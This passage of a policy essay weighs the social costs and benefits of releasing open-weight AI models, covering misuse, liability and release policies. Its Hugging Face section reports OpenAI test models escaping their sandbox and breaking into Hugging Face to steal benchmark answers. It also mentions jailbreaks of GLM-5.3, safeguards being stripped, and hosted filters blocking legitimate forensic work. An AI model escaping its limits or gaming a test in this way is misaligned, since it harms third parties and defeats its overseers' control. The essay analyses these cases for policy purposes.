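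The work also revealed a weakness in one precaution, reducing the biology material in training data. OpenAI had roughly halved some of this material for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro had a clearer effect.

These findings apply to one model in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

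If someone used a released model in a biological attack, the victims could be anywhere, and governments would pay for much of the response. Bengio and colleagues list vaccine stockpiles and the screening of synthetic DNA orders among the possible defences against such an attack. If a release makes more of this protection necessary, the public and the companies that screen orders bear an external cost even if no attack happens.

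Organisations connected to developers pay for some protection. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on resilience to AI. Such gifts may reduce harm, but the donor chooses the amount, which does not automatically rise when a release is more harmful. The gifts therefore give a developer little reason to consider the harm when it decides whether to publish a particular model.

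### Why the losses rarely return to the developer

A developer pays for a loss only if someone links the loss to its model and thinks a claim is worth pursuing. Often the first obstacle is that each loss is small. If a fraudster takes $300 from each of 10,000 people, they lose $3 million in total, but no single victim would spend $20,000 on an investigation to recover $300. A group of victims could share the cost, or the police could investigate, but they would still need evidence linking the fraud to the model.

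After a release, the developer has no logs of how others use the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers can no longer trace a case of misuse to its source. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes open-weight models, produced the framework together. The statement is more credible because Z.AI has no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

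A model's output rarely identifies the model that produced it. A hosted service can add a hidden marker to every image it produces, but users who hold the weights can turn such markers off and remove the developer's other safeguards. Abuse images sometimes carry information about the software and add-on models that produced them, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, but offenders can delete it. A text message or a piece of malicious code may have no such information to delete.

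Investigators who find a derivative model must still work out whose weights it came from. If several people contributed to it, they may disagree about which modification made the harm possible. How much responsibility the original developer then bears is a question of legal causation.

The effects of these obstacles multiply. Suppose that in half of all cases victims discover that the offender used AI, in half of those investigators identify the model, and in half of those they trace it to its original developer. If the cases cause equal harm and courts make the developer pay in full every time, χ, the share of the harm that the developer pays for, is only 0.125. These fractions are invented, but even if each stage succeeds fairly often, developers don't pay for most of the harm.

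The add-on models that offenders trade are small and easy to share, and they work offline. A victim who persuades a website to delete one cannot remove the copies on private computers. New harm can therefore occur years after the release, when the developer may have gone out of business.

Small harms are the hardest to trace, so they can cost the developer less than one famous incident even when they add up to more harm.

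### What release adds to the harm from hosted models

Hosted models also cause harm that their developers do not pay for. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites a September 2026 revelation that someone had used Claude, which Anthropic offers only as a hosted model, "in ways that could support" work on biological weapons. Zhang reports that Anthropic had acknowledged in February that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping a moderately well-resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

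The objection is correct, and it limits what the second premise can prove. Harm to outsiders would be a reason to worry about powerful AI models even if nobody published any weights, so only the harm that release adds counts towards H.

Much of that addition comes from the developer's loss of control. A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, stop it, or restrict access to selected customers. According to Zhang, Anthropic limited Mythos to selected customers because of concerns about hacking. These measures do not prevent all misuse, but a developer gives them up when it publishes the weights.

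Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that releasing weights increases systemic risks or the risk of losing control over AI systems, so they leave both out of their list of risks that release increases. They also expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because those models are hard to run and adapt. The offenders who make abuse images at home use much smaller models, so a release can do more harm of one kind and less of another depending on the model's size.

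Published incident reports are a poor way to compare misuse of hosted and open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues draw part of their evidence on cyberattacks from AI companies' own security analyses, and a company can study misuse most easily on its own servers. A hosted model may appear in more reports only because its developer could look for misuse. A lack of reports about an open-weight model is therefore weak evidence that nobody misuses it.

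Release can also change who pays for harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose people would do harm worth 60 with a hosted model and 100 if its weights were public, so H is 40. Because the developer has records of hosted use, victims can make it pay for 20% of the harm from the hosted model, or 12. After a release, victims can trace much less of the harm to the developer, so it pays for only 5% of the total, or 5. The developer therefore pays 7 less even though total harm is 40 higher.

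The formula for the incentive gap, B − (1 − χ)H, leaves out this saving because it uses the same χ for both policies. With χ at 0.05, it gives a gap of B − 38. If χ instead changes with the policy, release is worth π + B − 40 to society and π + 7 to the developer, so the gap is B − 47. The difference of 9 is the fall in χ, 0.15, multiplied by the 60 of harm that would have occurred under hosted access. If victims recover nothing under either policy, χ is zero, the saving disappears and the gap is B − 40.

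## Benefits to others that the developer cannot charge for

The argument that developers too often release weights leaves out the external benefit, B. For example, a small firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers may save thousands of dollars a year, none of which goes to the developer.

Developers seem to recover little of this value at first. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate from Hugging Face records that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs to the developer. They attribute the releases to developers' longer-term aims, so the shortfall does not measure how much others gain.

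B is measured relative to hosted access, so it excludes an answer that a student could get from the hosted version at the same price. Close substitutes that are already public reduce both B and H.

### Lower prices and more competition

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, examined prices between May and September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many models. Sixteen companies offered the open model DeepSeek-V3, whereas only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. The average price, weighted by use, was $0.23 per million tokens for open models and $1.86 for closed models.

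Open-weight and closed models also differ in quality, so competition between hosts may not explain the whole price gap. The gap can be much smaller among leading models. The investor Tunguz calculated in July 2026 that the median leading open-weight model cost about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though the cheapest of them cost about 90% less.

Customers' savings also overstate the gain to society, because much of the money saved is profit that sellers lose. Suppose 100 customers each pay $10 for a service that costs $4 to supply, and competition from an open model brings the price down to $4. Those customers save $600, which the sellers lose. Another 50 customers, who value the service at $7 on average, now buy it and gain an average of $3 each. Customers are $750 better off, but only the new customers' $150 adds to B. If the open model is also cheaper to run, the computing power saved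 adds to B too.

Nagle and Yue's headline estimate of $24.8 billion for 2025 needs this correction and another, because it measures savings that users could have made but did not. For each closed model on OpenRouter, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model that scored higher on a standard test and cost less, then calculated what customers would have saved by switching. The typical saving was about 70% of spending, which they applied to an estimated world market of $35.1 billion.

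They also estimated that, without open models, users across the whole market would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more for the cheapest closed models that were at least as good. Economists, including Manuel Hoffmann, Nagle and Yanuo Zhou in 2024, have valued older open-source software in a similar way, by working out what proprietary substitutes would cost.

The larger figure is based on the assumption that customers care only about test scores and price. Customers may have good reasons to stay with a closed model, including the cost of rewriting software that depends on it and the wish for an established supplier they can hold legally responsible. Closed models also remain better at some work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of multi-step computer tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model scored 67.9% (Carey, *Mozilla Report*). Customers could also have achieved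 some of the missed savings by switching to cheaper closed models.

The smaller figure probably understates the savings. It holds the prices of closed models fixed, although their developers might have charged more without open competitors. It also leaves out models that people run on their own machines and models they have fine-tuned. Both estimates extrapolate from a service that handles just under 1% of the market. They also cover all open models together, so neither gives the value of B for a single release.

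Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. Meta commissioned the foundation's earlier review of the evidence, which Nagle (2025) introduced in *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy*. These connections are a reason to check the assumptions closely, though Nagle and Yue published the much smaller estimate beside the larger one.

Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens has grown from about a fifth in Nagle and Yue's data to 69.1% in mid-2026 by Tunguz's count. The realised savings are therefore probably higher now, although a token from a cheap model represents less spending than one from an expensive model.

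Open models may also have lowered prices across the market. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open AI, found that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. It credited open models with much of the fall, according to Business Standard (2026). *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) offers some support for this. It analysed 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and found that the decline accelerated around May 2024, when the open model DeepSeek-V2 appeared at $0.14 per million tokens.

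But OpenAI launched the cheaper GPT-4o in the same month, so the data cannot separate the two effects. Du also tested many dates and kept the one with the strongest result, which makes the break look more certain than it is. DeepSeek could have charged $0.14 for a hosted model without publishing its weights, so only the further price cuts that came from other companies hosting or adapting the model belong in B.

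The market has become less concentrated too. Du uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of companies' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. DeepSeek gained 13 percentage points, less than half of OpenAI's loss, so other companies, some of them closed developers, must have gained the rest.

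In theory, a rule requiring full openness can greatly raise total welfare, from about 60 to 194 in one numerical example in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*.

Some of the benefit goes to large companies. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and others backed a letter asking US policymakers to preserve access to downloadable models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Nvidia and Dell sell hardware that runs such models, so they profit from releases that other companies paid for.

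### Privacy, control and research

Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) that companies adopt Chinese open models because they are cheap and easy to fine-tune. A company that holds the weights can also keep its data in-house, and can keep using the same model if the developer raises the price of the hosted version, changes it, withdraws it or goes bankrupt. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, from the Open Source Initiative, a group that campaigns for open software, lists privacy, control and the ability to inspect a model among the reasons for adoption.

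These benefits are hard to value because nobody buys them separately. Commey includes them in the value of release but varies their size as an assumption rather than measuring it. Some potential users also miss out because of a misunderstanding. Nagle and Yue met organisations that feared foreign agents could intercept their queries to a foreign model even when the model ran on the organisations' own machines.

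A developer could provide much of the privacy without a public release by licensing a private copy to a hospital that promises not to share it. The hospital's records would stay in-house, and the developer could charge for part of the benefit that it would give away in an open release. However, a small clinic might not be able to afford the licence, and each extra copy increases the risk that someone steals the model.

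Public weights also help independent researchers. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by reading and changing the numbers inside it as it runs, which they cannot do through a service that returns only text. With public weights, a university team can do this work without the developer's permission, and a second team can check the result. If the research produces a better way to detect deception, developers of closed models can use it without paying the developer that released the weights. The findings may not carry over to larger hosted models, which limits their value.

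### Defence and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate an attack on its own systems.

Between 9 and 13 July, an AI agent system, software in which models choose and carry out actions by themselves, broke into part of Hugging Face's network. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents used a malicious dataset to run their own code on a machine that processes datasets. They then collected passwords and access keys and spread to several internal groups of machines over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its site.

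Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff contained the intrusion before they began the detailed review (EconoTimes, *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks*, 2026). They still had to work out what the agents had done from a log of 17,613 actions (Hugging Face, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, 2026).

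The team first tried commercial hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, though Hugging Face did not name them. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety systems could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on its own machines. Agents using the model reconstructed the sequence of events from the log, identified the passwords and keys involved, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face said the work took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen passwords in the log never left its systems.

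On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders had been its own models. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, after reducing their tendency to refuse. The models were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software they used to install packages and got online through it. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI's later technical report attributes the intrusion mainly to the prototype, which the company never intended to release.

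The case is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct legitimate defence and that defenders can use an open-weight model instead. It also supports the claim that the developer goes unpaid, because Z.AI did not host the model for this work and so could not bill for it. Z.AI did gain publicity and some reputational benefit when Chinese media reported GLM's role.

It is unclear how often defenders face this problem. Hugging Face is an unusual victim because it has the hardware and staff to run a large model at short notice, and it has a commercial interest in open models. A hospital under attack might have to hire a security firm before it could run one. The only measurable gain was faster analysis after the danger had passed, and Hugging Face did not put a monetary value on it. If another open-weight model could have done the same work, not all of that gain can be credited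 to the release of GLM 5.2.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

### Selective access as an alternative

After the intrusion, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, its team might have been able to analyse the log on a hosted model, though this would have sent the stolen passwords to an outside company. OpenAI also brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. Selective access can therefore support some outside research on models that the public cannot download.

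The main weakness of restricted access is that the developer has to choose who receives the model, and an organisation may not know that it needs the model until someone attacks it. Public release makes the model available to defenders whom nobody would have thought to approve, but also to attackers.

Commey calculates how much release adds for each group. Let λ (lambda) be the yearly rate at which a group would obtain an adequate substitute anyway, and q the model's usefulness to that group. On average, release increases the group's capability at time t by

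q × e^(−λt)

Commey sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders spread across many organisations. After one year, release adds 39% of q for those attackers and 50% for the defenders, because the attackers are more likely to have found another model by then. Opportunistic attackers gain almost all of q because they would hardly look for another model, so their λ is close to zero. Under these assumed rates, release can help defenders more than it helps a foreign intelligence agency and still increase petty crime.

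A developer could also give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. This head start helps only if they deploy their defences before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders deploy at a yearly rate μ (mu) and the head start lasts τ (tau) years, the chance of success under Commey's assumptions is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose defenders need six months on average (μ = 2) and λ = 0.95. A six-month head start then works 52% of the time and a one-year head start 64%. Even an unlimited head start would work only 68% of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. A head start also makes everyone outside the selected group wait longer for lower prices and a model they can run themselves.

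## How large the gap is, and in which direction

The direction of the incentive gap depends on whether the external benefit, B, exceeds the unpaid part of the extra harm, H. Nobody has measured B or H for a real release. But researchers have measured how closely open-weight models follow closed ones. Commey has also modelled how the best release policy depends on how fast people find substitutes.

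### Measuring harm against substitutes

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of measuring marginal risk, the risk that open models add compared with closed models and older technologies such as web search. Suppose 30% of novices complete a hacking exercise with a newly released model, and 26% complete it with a search engine and the hosted models they already use. A test of the new model alone would give 30%, but its release adds only 4 percentage points to the completion rate.

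*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, summarises their six-step method. An assessor specifies who might misuse the model and how, then estimates how much of that harm would happen without open models and how well existing defences would work against it. Next, the assessor looks for evidence of the harm that release would add and asks how hard that added harm would be to defend against. Finally, the assessor states the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

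In February 2024, when Llama 2 was a prominent open model, Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, did not clearly assess marginal risk. Some disagreements arose because researchers had covered different steps of risk assessment. By January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there was broad agreement that marginal risk was the right measure. But in November 2026, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with the baselines needed to measure it.

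How well a hosted model substitutes for an open-weight one with the same hacking ability depends on the user. It serves a company testing its own network well, but it refuses a criminal's requests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple ways of getting past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI. These techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.AI, so the comparison deserves an independent check. If it is right, an assessor who compares only the two models' abilities will underestimate H.

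The comparison should also use the most dangerous version that someone could make from the weights. Few people can retrain a large model, but Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking ability of two open-weight models with that of closed models released earlier. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, four months earlier.

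AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks. One imitates a company with about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and because the simulated networks have no staff or software defending them. In 2025, AISI measured lags of six to ten months.

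In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. This lag may look longer than AISI's partly because the tests differ. The closed frontier had also moved sharply in April 2026, when AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI had warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

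The lag in general ability is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured it by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Epoch AI found that the lag on its own general index has averaged four months since January 2026.

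| Source | What the tests measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

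The measured gap depends partly on whether the test questions are public. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, which would inflate their models' scores. All these measures also leave out closed models that companies have not released.

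The lag measures the time since a closed model first reached the same ability, so a short lag doesn't show that release adds little harm, though it is often taken as evidence of that. H depends on how soon people could have obtained the ability without this particular release, which for a criminal often means waiting for another open model. Raschka's figures give some indication of that wait, since they put the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot had kept its weights private, the best open model available to the public might have been about three months less advanced, or less if another company's model scores in between.

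The lag also gives defenders time to prepare, as AISI points out. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before models such as GLM-5.3 gave attackers similar abilities. Finding these flaws protects users only once someone repairs them and users install the repairs. Commey assumes that selected defenders need 4.8 months on average to deploy a protection. On that assumption, a defender would finish within a four-month lag 57% of the time and within a seven-month lag 77%.

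Publishing a security fix long before users receive it can make an attack easier. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but had not yet sent to users. The model used the changes in each fix to identify the flaw and build a working attack, which could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a web page. It did this for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

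Low prices also increase the number of possible attackers. AISI estimated that one long network test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. These estimates use advertised prices for running the models and leave out the attacker's own work.

### Commey's comparison of four release policies

Commey considers a laboratory that has already built a model useful for both attack and defence. The model's possible users are sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders. If the laboratory withholds the model, sophisticated attackers might steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries, train their own model on a hosted model's answers or wait for a foreign release. Defenders also look for substitutes, usually with less money, while opportunistic attackers make little effort to find any.

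The laboratory can choose between four policies:

- hosted access, for an indefinite period;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before everyone else can download it;
- immediate release of the weights with safeguards that users can remove;
- immediate release with minimal restrictions.

Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 came close to a defender-first window. Tse and colleagues report that security partners evaluated the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The purpose was partly different, since partners who evaluate a model do not necessarily use it for defense.

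Under hosted access, each group that looks for a substitute has a constant chance of finding one in any short period. The waiting time then follows an exponential distribution, with an average of 1/λ years. Commey's baseline gives sophisticated attackers an average wait of 1.05 years and defenders 1.43 years. Welfare under a policy, W, is

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b − h(Δ) − m] dt − I

Here b is the yearly benefit to society from access and m is the yearly harm from opportunistic attackers. Δ is the gap between what sophisticated attackers and defenders can do, and h(Δ) is the expected harm from that gap, which rises faster as the gap widens. I is a one-time loss, such as the loss from copies that nobody can recall. Commey discounts the future at a rate ρ (rho) of 0.35 a year, so the present value of a constant yearly flow is 1/0.35, or about 2.9, times its yearly amount.

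#### When withholding stops being worthwhile

A simpler version of the model, in which harm rises in a straight line, gives an exact threshold between hosted access and release. Suppose sophisticated attackers would do a certain amount of harm, after discounting, if they had the model from the first day. Under hosted access they still do part of it, because they eventually find a substitute. That part is

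λ / (λ + ρ)

With Commey's baseline rate of 0.95, it is 0.95/1.30, or 73%. Withholding the model prevents only the other 27%.

Now suppose these attackers would never find a substitute. Let θ (theta) be the advantage that hosted access would then have over release, written as a fraction of the same total harm. Release is the better policy when λ/(λ + ρ) is greater than θ, or equivalently when λ is greater than

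λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

If θ is 0.6, λ* is 0.525, so release is better whenever attackers would find a substitute in less than 1.9 years on average. If θ is 0.8, release is better only if they would find one in less than about 8.6 months on average.

A threshold exists only if θ lies between 0 and 1. When opportunistic misuse or the loss from irrecoverable copies is large enough, θ is 1 or more, and hosted access is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. When the benefits of access are large enough, θ is zero or less, and release is better even if those attackers never find any. The common argument that "they will get it anyway" therefore covers only part of the comparison, because it concerns only sophisticated attackers.

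#### The baseline and how far it depends on the inputs

For the full model, Commey chose a baseline value for every input, then tried 2,048 other combinations of values for 13 of the inputs. The table gives welfare at the baseline and the share of combinations in which each policy ranks first. The share for the defender-first window under wide ranges is calculated as 100% minus the other three shares.

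| Policy | Baseline welfare | Share, reference ranges | Share, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Hosted access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The units are arbitrary, so only the differences matter. The best window at the baseline lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so its length is not a recommendation. That window beats immediate release with safeguards by only 0.045.

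Safeguards make a large difference even though sophisticated attackers can remove them. The baseline assumes that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, and at that rate welfare is 0.347 higher under release with safeguards than under hosted access. Each percentage point of deterrence adds about 0.018 to welfare, so this advantage disappears if safeguards deter less than about 42% of such misuse. Fasano and colleagues usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques, which suggests that 62% could be too high for some models. However, their tests do not measure deterrence directly, since many casual offenders may give up at the first refusal.

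The shares depend strongly on the range of values Commey allows for each input. With narrow ranges, hosted access wins only 7.7% of combinations and minimally restricted release 0.5%. With wide ranges, hosted access wins almost as often as release with safeguards. The wide ranges include cases where opportunistic attackers do far more harm, and others where access to the weights brings no extra benefit. The 43.6% share for release with safeguards therefore describes the combinations Commey chose to try, not the probability that this option is best.

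In this model, the harm done by opportunistic attackers and the benefits to ordinary users do more to determine the best policy than the length of the lag, which gets much of the attention in public debate. Hosted access is the best policy in 2.5% of the reference combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range and 38.2% when it is in the highest. As the benefits of access rise from their lowest quarter to their highest, its share falls from 31.5% to 6.5%. Faster substitution by sophisticated attackers has a smaller effect, reducing the share from 25.3% to 12.9%.

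Commey ranks the policies only by their value to society and does not estimate the developer's profit or χ, the share of the harm that the developer internalises. The baseline therefore does not show whether a developer would release too often.

#### What nobody has measured

All of Commey's inputs are illustrative. Six quantities would have to be measured before the model could guide a real decision:

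1. how long sophisticated attackers need to find an adequate substitute by any route;
2. how long defenders of different kinds need to find one that they can legally use, and what it costs them;
3. how long defenders take to turn access to a model into working protection;
4. how many attackers can act only because a model is easy to download, and how much harm they do;
5. how much extra defensive work wider access produces, and how the cost of turning a model's ability into an attack compares with the cost of turning it into protection;
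6. how often hosted providers block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive data on their own systems meanwhile.

The published lags measure none of these. A sophisticated attacker may steal a closed model's weights before any open model matches it, and a small hospital may still be unable to run an open model a year after its release. The Firefox experiment comes closer to measuring the fifth, because it puts a price on a working attack, but it does not give the price of protecting against that attack.

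### A rough calculation

Even without measurements, a calculation can identify which unknowns matter most. Take one release of a leading open-weight model and suppose that both its external benefit and its extra harm last until another developer publishes an equally good model, after T years. If the yearly benefit is v, the yearly harm from everyday misuse is u, and the release adds a yearly chance p of a disaster costing L, the incentive gap is

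T × [v − (1 − χ)(u + pL)]

L is assumed to be $100 billion. The other values below are guesses, with wide ranges because there is little evidence. Nagle and Yue's smaller estimate, $350 million to $1.23 billion for all open models in 2025, gives some idea of the scale of the benefit, though one release can account for only part of that total. The shortest value of T is close to the three months between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo.

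With every input at its central value, the gap is +$23 million, so release is worth slightly more to society than to the developer. The last two columns give the gap when one input changes and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Gap at low value | Gap at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External benefit per year, v | $50m | $150m | $500m | −$27m | +$198m |
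| Everyday misuse per year, u | $20m | $100m | $500m | +$61m | −$167m |
| Added yearly chance of disaster, p | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | +$27m | −$448m |
| Time to an equal open model, T | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | +$11m | +$46m |
| Internalised share, χ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | +$20m | +$31m |

The gap varies most with p, the amount the release adds to the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. Under the central values, the gap changes sign once p exceeds about 1 in 1,700. Experience can hardly settle whether it does, because even if p were 1 in 1,700, ten years would pass without such a disaster 99.4% of the time. Tests of dangerous abilities can inform a judgement about p, but they cannot measure it that precisely.

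Everyday misuse and the external benefit can also change the sign of the gap, and both are easier to study. Police records, fraud surveys and hosting data could narrow the range for u, and surveys of what users would do without open models could do the same for v.

A longer wait for a substitute changes the size of the gap but not its sign, because it extends the benefit and the harm equally. The sign could change if the harm outlasted the benefit. If the benefit ended after six months but the harm continued for nine, the gap would fall from +$23 million to about −$3 million. The harm could last longer if defenders found a substitute sooner than attackers did, or if people kept misusing old copies after legitimate users had moved to a better model.

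Within the range given, the internalised share barely matters to the sign. That range reflects how rarely victims can trace harm to a developer.

These results suggest that the size and direction of the gap depend on the model. A small translation model has little effect on the chance of disaster and probably causes little everyday harm, so its release is likely to be worth more to society than to its developer. The claim that developers release too much is more plausible for the first open-weight models to reach a dangerous ability, when their safeguards are also easy to remove. GLM-5.3 may be one of these, given the Firefox attacks, although the same abilities also help people find and repair flaws.

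Recent events have made the higher estimates of everyday misuse harder to dismiss. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of serious software flaws disclosed in October 2026, which some called "Black October", as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Lambert's best guess is that more people had started working to find and repair flaws, which is partly good news. A disclosed flaw is also not an attack, and the number of disclosures does not separate the effect of open models from that of hosted ones.

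### When small additions accumulate

The build-up of small risks that Bengio and colleagues warn about can arise in two ways.

Comparing each model only with its immediate predecessor can hide the cumulative increase in harm, because the baseline moves with each release. If each release raises the yearly harm from misuse by 5% above the level just before it, the harm is about 80% higher after 12 releases. A reviewer who compares each model with its predecessor sees only 12 increases of 5%, each of which may look acceptable. Using a fixed starting date reveals the full increase, but that comparison also has to account for how society has adapted, since better defences could offset part of the harm.

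The other is that each developer can excuse its own release by pointing to the others'. Suppose three companies are ready to publish equally capable models, one month apart, and that having at least one of them public adds harm of 120 a year. If only the first company holds back, the second publishes a month later, and society avoids harm of 10. Once one model is public, releasing the others adds no harm. The marginal harms of the three releases therefore total only 10, yet if all three companies held back for a year, society would avoid harm of 120.

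The same reasoning applies to benefits. If having one of the models public brings others a benefit of 60 a year, society loses 60 a year when all the companies hold back, yet each company can correctly say that its own release adds little of that benefit. Considering the companies together raises the stakes but does not determine whether the net effect of release is good or bad. It does change which decision matters, because the companies can together achieve a result that none of them can achieve alone. A government that controls only its own developers has a similar difficulty. Commey notes that American limits on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained.

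Comparing open models only with the closed frontier can hide how dangerous they are becoming. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. This saves effort where a release is unlikely to add much risk. But if the closed frontier keeps advancing, open models that stay the same distance behind it also become more dangerous. GLM-5.3 trailed the frontier in hacking by six to seven months but could still attack a browser that 200 million people use. Tse and colleagues also advise developers to review periodically whether the overall trend in ability has changed the point at which release is acceptable. Such reviews would detect this growing danger, but a developer that does them alone and decides not to release gives up the gains while its rivals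 publish.

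## Who is liable today when a modified model does harm

A victim who traces harm to a model still has to persuade a court that the model's original developer should pay. The argument's third premise is that such claims are weak, so developers pay for little of the harm from derivative models. Courts have decided very few of these claims, so some of their apparent weakness is only uncertainty about how courts would rule.

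Ana is a hypothetical victim who lives in California. An American company publishes the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws but refuses to help attack computers. A hobbyist trains the refusals away and posts the modified model online for free. A criminal uses it to break into the computers at Ana's hospital and lock its records. Her doctors have to postpone an operation, and she has a stroke that the operation would have prevented. Her medical bills and lost wages come to $600,000, and a jury values her pain and disability at another $400,000.

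The criminal is plainly liable but lives abroad under a false name. The hobbyist may be liable too but has no savings. If the hospital neglected its security, Ana may recover damages from the hospital or its insurer. The developer is the other possible defendant with money.

No federal statute specifies whether the developer owes Ana anything, although legislators in California, New York and other states have tried to write such liability into law, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*. She therefore has to rely mainly on tort law, the largely judge-made rules under which people sue for injuries. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its developers under current law. That leaves negligence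 as her main claim.

### Whether the developer was careless

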